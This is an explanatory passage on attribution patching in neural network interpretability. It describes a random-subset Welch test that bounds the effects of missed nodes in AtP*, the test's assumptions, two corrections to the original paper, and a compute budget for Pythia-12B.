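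The test starts from the hypothesis that a node's effect is at least $\theta$ in size and asks whether the data rule this out. With $m_+$ runs that include the node, $m_-$ that don't, and standard deviations $s_+$ and $s_-$, the test statistic is

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |d_n|}{\text{SE}_n}, \qquad \text{SE}_n = \sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{m_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{m_-}}$$

The smallest $\theta$ that the data rule out is therefore $|d_n| + t^{*}\,\text{SE}_n$, where $t^{*}$ is about 2.33 for 99% confidence when both groups are large. The limit for the whole run is the largest of these values over all unverified nodes. It needs no correction for the number of nodes, because it can be too low only if the test fails for the node with the largest missed effect.

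With 10,000 runs and $p = 0.03$, for example, each node is in about 300 runs and absent from 9,700. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups, the standard error is 0.029, and a node with a difference of 0.02 gets a limit of 0.09. The limit for the whole run is higher because, among 68,000 nodes with no effect, the largest difference would be about 4.3 standard errors by chance. This gives an overall limit of about 0.2. Halving this limit would take four times as many runs.

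The limit is useful when compared with the verified effects. If the limit is 0.2 and twenty verified nodes have effects above 0.3, it is very unlikely that another node with an effect above 0.3 was missed. If the limit stops falling as runs accumulate, there may be a false negative, and the node that sets the limit is the one to patch next.

Kramár and colleagues plot the limit at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence for the nodes outside the top 1,024 in the AtP\* ranking. In one of their two examples, AtP\* missed a node with a fairly large effect, and the limit reached the size of that effect reasonably early. In the other, which used many prompt pairs, AtP\* had no large false negative, and the limit kept falling as they added runs.

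### What the test assumes

The main assumption is that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of the separate effects of its nodes. When nodes interact in pairs, the expected difference for a node includes $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others. Suppose a query has a true effect of 0.5, but 20 other nodes can redirect the same head, and patching any one of them along with the query reduces the query's effect by 0.3. The interactions add up to −6. With $p = 0.03$, the expected difference is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, so with enough runs the limit could settle below the query's true effect.

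A smaller $p$ reduces this bias, to 0.06 when $p$ is 0.01. It might seem to require more runs, because each node appears in fewer of them. But the metric also varies less when each subset is smaller. For a single prompt pair with purely additive effects, the two changes cancel exactly:

$$\text{SE}_n = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{n' \neq n} I(n')^2}$$

The sum covers the other nodes that the subsets can include, so leaving out the verified nodes, which have the largest effects, helps a lot. The published pseudocode draws subsets from all nodes, although the paper's introduction describes patching subsets of the unverified nodes. When Kramár and colleagues tested subsampling as a search method, values of $p$ above 0.03 consistently did worse.

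Welch's test also assumes that the changes in the metric are approximately normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to be true in their data. They suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the runs instead of assuming a distribution, may be more reliable but takes more compute.

With many prompt pairs, the test bounds only a node's average signed effect. A query that raises the metric on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the other half has an average effect of zero, so it can pass the test no matter how large its effect is on each pair. Kramár and colleagues report that effects often cancel across pairs this way. The test also does not cover a query and key that matter only when both change.

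The paper has two slips that need correcting in any new implementation. The pseudocode for the variance subtracts the squared mean from the sum of squares, but it should first multiply the squared mean by the number of runs. This mistake makes the limit too loose, which is safer than making it too tight. The appendix also describes searching for the largest threshold that gives a small enough p-value, but the search should be for the smallest, as the main text correctly says.

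### A budget for Pythia-12B

Pythia-12B has 1,440 heads with four nodes each, so a 12-token prompt has 69,120 attention nodes. The table compares the number of forward passes needed for exhaustive patching and for the steps above. A backward pass counts as two forward passes, and the random-subset test uses 10,000 runs.

| Step | One prompt pair | 120 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every attention node | 69,120 | 8,294,400 |
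| Attribution patching with the QK fix | Less than 6 | Less than 720 |
| GradDrop | About 72 | Left out, as recommended for many pairs |
| Verify 1,024 nodes | 1,024 | 122,880 |
| Random-subset test | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total without exhaustive patching | About 11,100 | About 133,600 |

For one pair, estimating and verifying take about 1,100 forward passes, 63 times fewer than patching everything. Adding the random-subset test reduces that factor to six, or to about 1.7 if the test uses 40,000 runs. With 120 pairs, the test adds only about 8% to the compute used by the other steps, because each run draws one pair at random. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that the test took much less compute than verification in their example with many pairs.

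Patching everything is often simpler for a single short prompt. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 69,120 passes on a 12-token prompt take about 20 quadrillion operations. Hardware that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish in a little over three minutes, though real patching code may be several times slower. This gives the true ranking, with no false negatives.

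Skipping the positions before the first changed token saves more passes without approximation. If that token is the eighth of 12, a search limited to queries and keys needs 14,400 passes.

Longer prompts have more nodes and make each pass slower, so the total time grows with at least the square of the prompt length. At 1,024 tokens, patching every attention node for one pair would take about 17 days on the same hardware, but verifying 1,024 of those nodes would take only about four minutes.

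Even when each node is a whole layer, a long prompt can leave too many layers and positions to patch one by one. Kramár and colleagues then suggest patching fixed blocks for a single prompt pair and random subsets for many pairs. They consider the random-subset test optional when missing a few nodes would do little harm. Claiming that no important query or key is missing requires either running that test and accepting its assumptions or patching every node.
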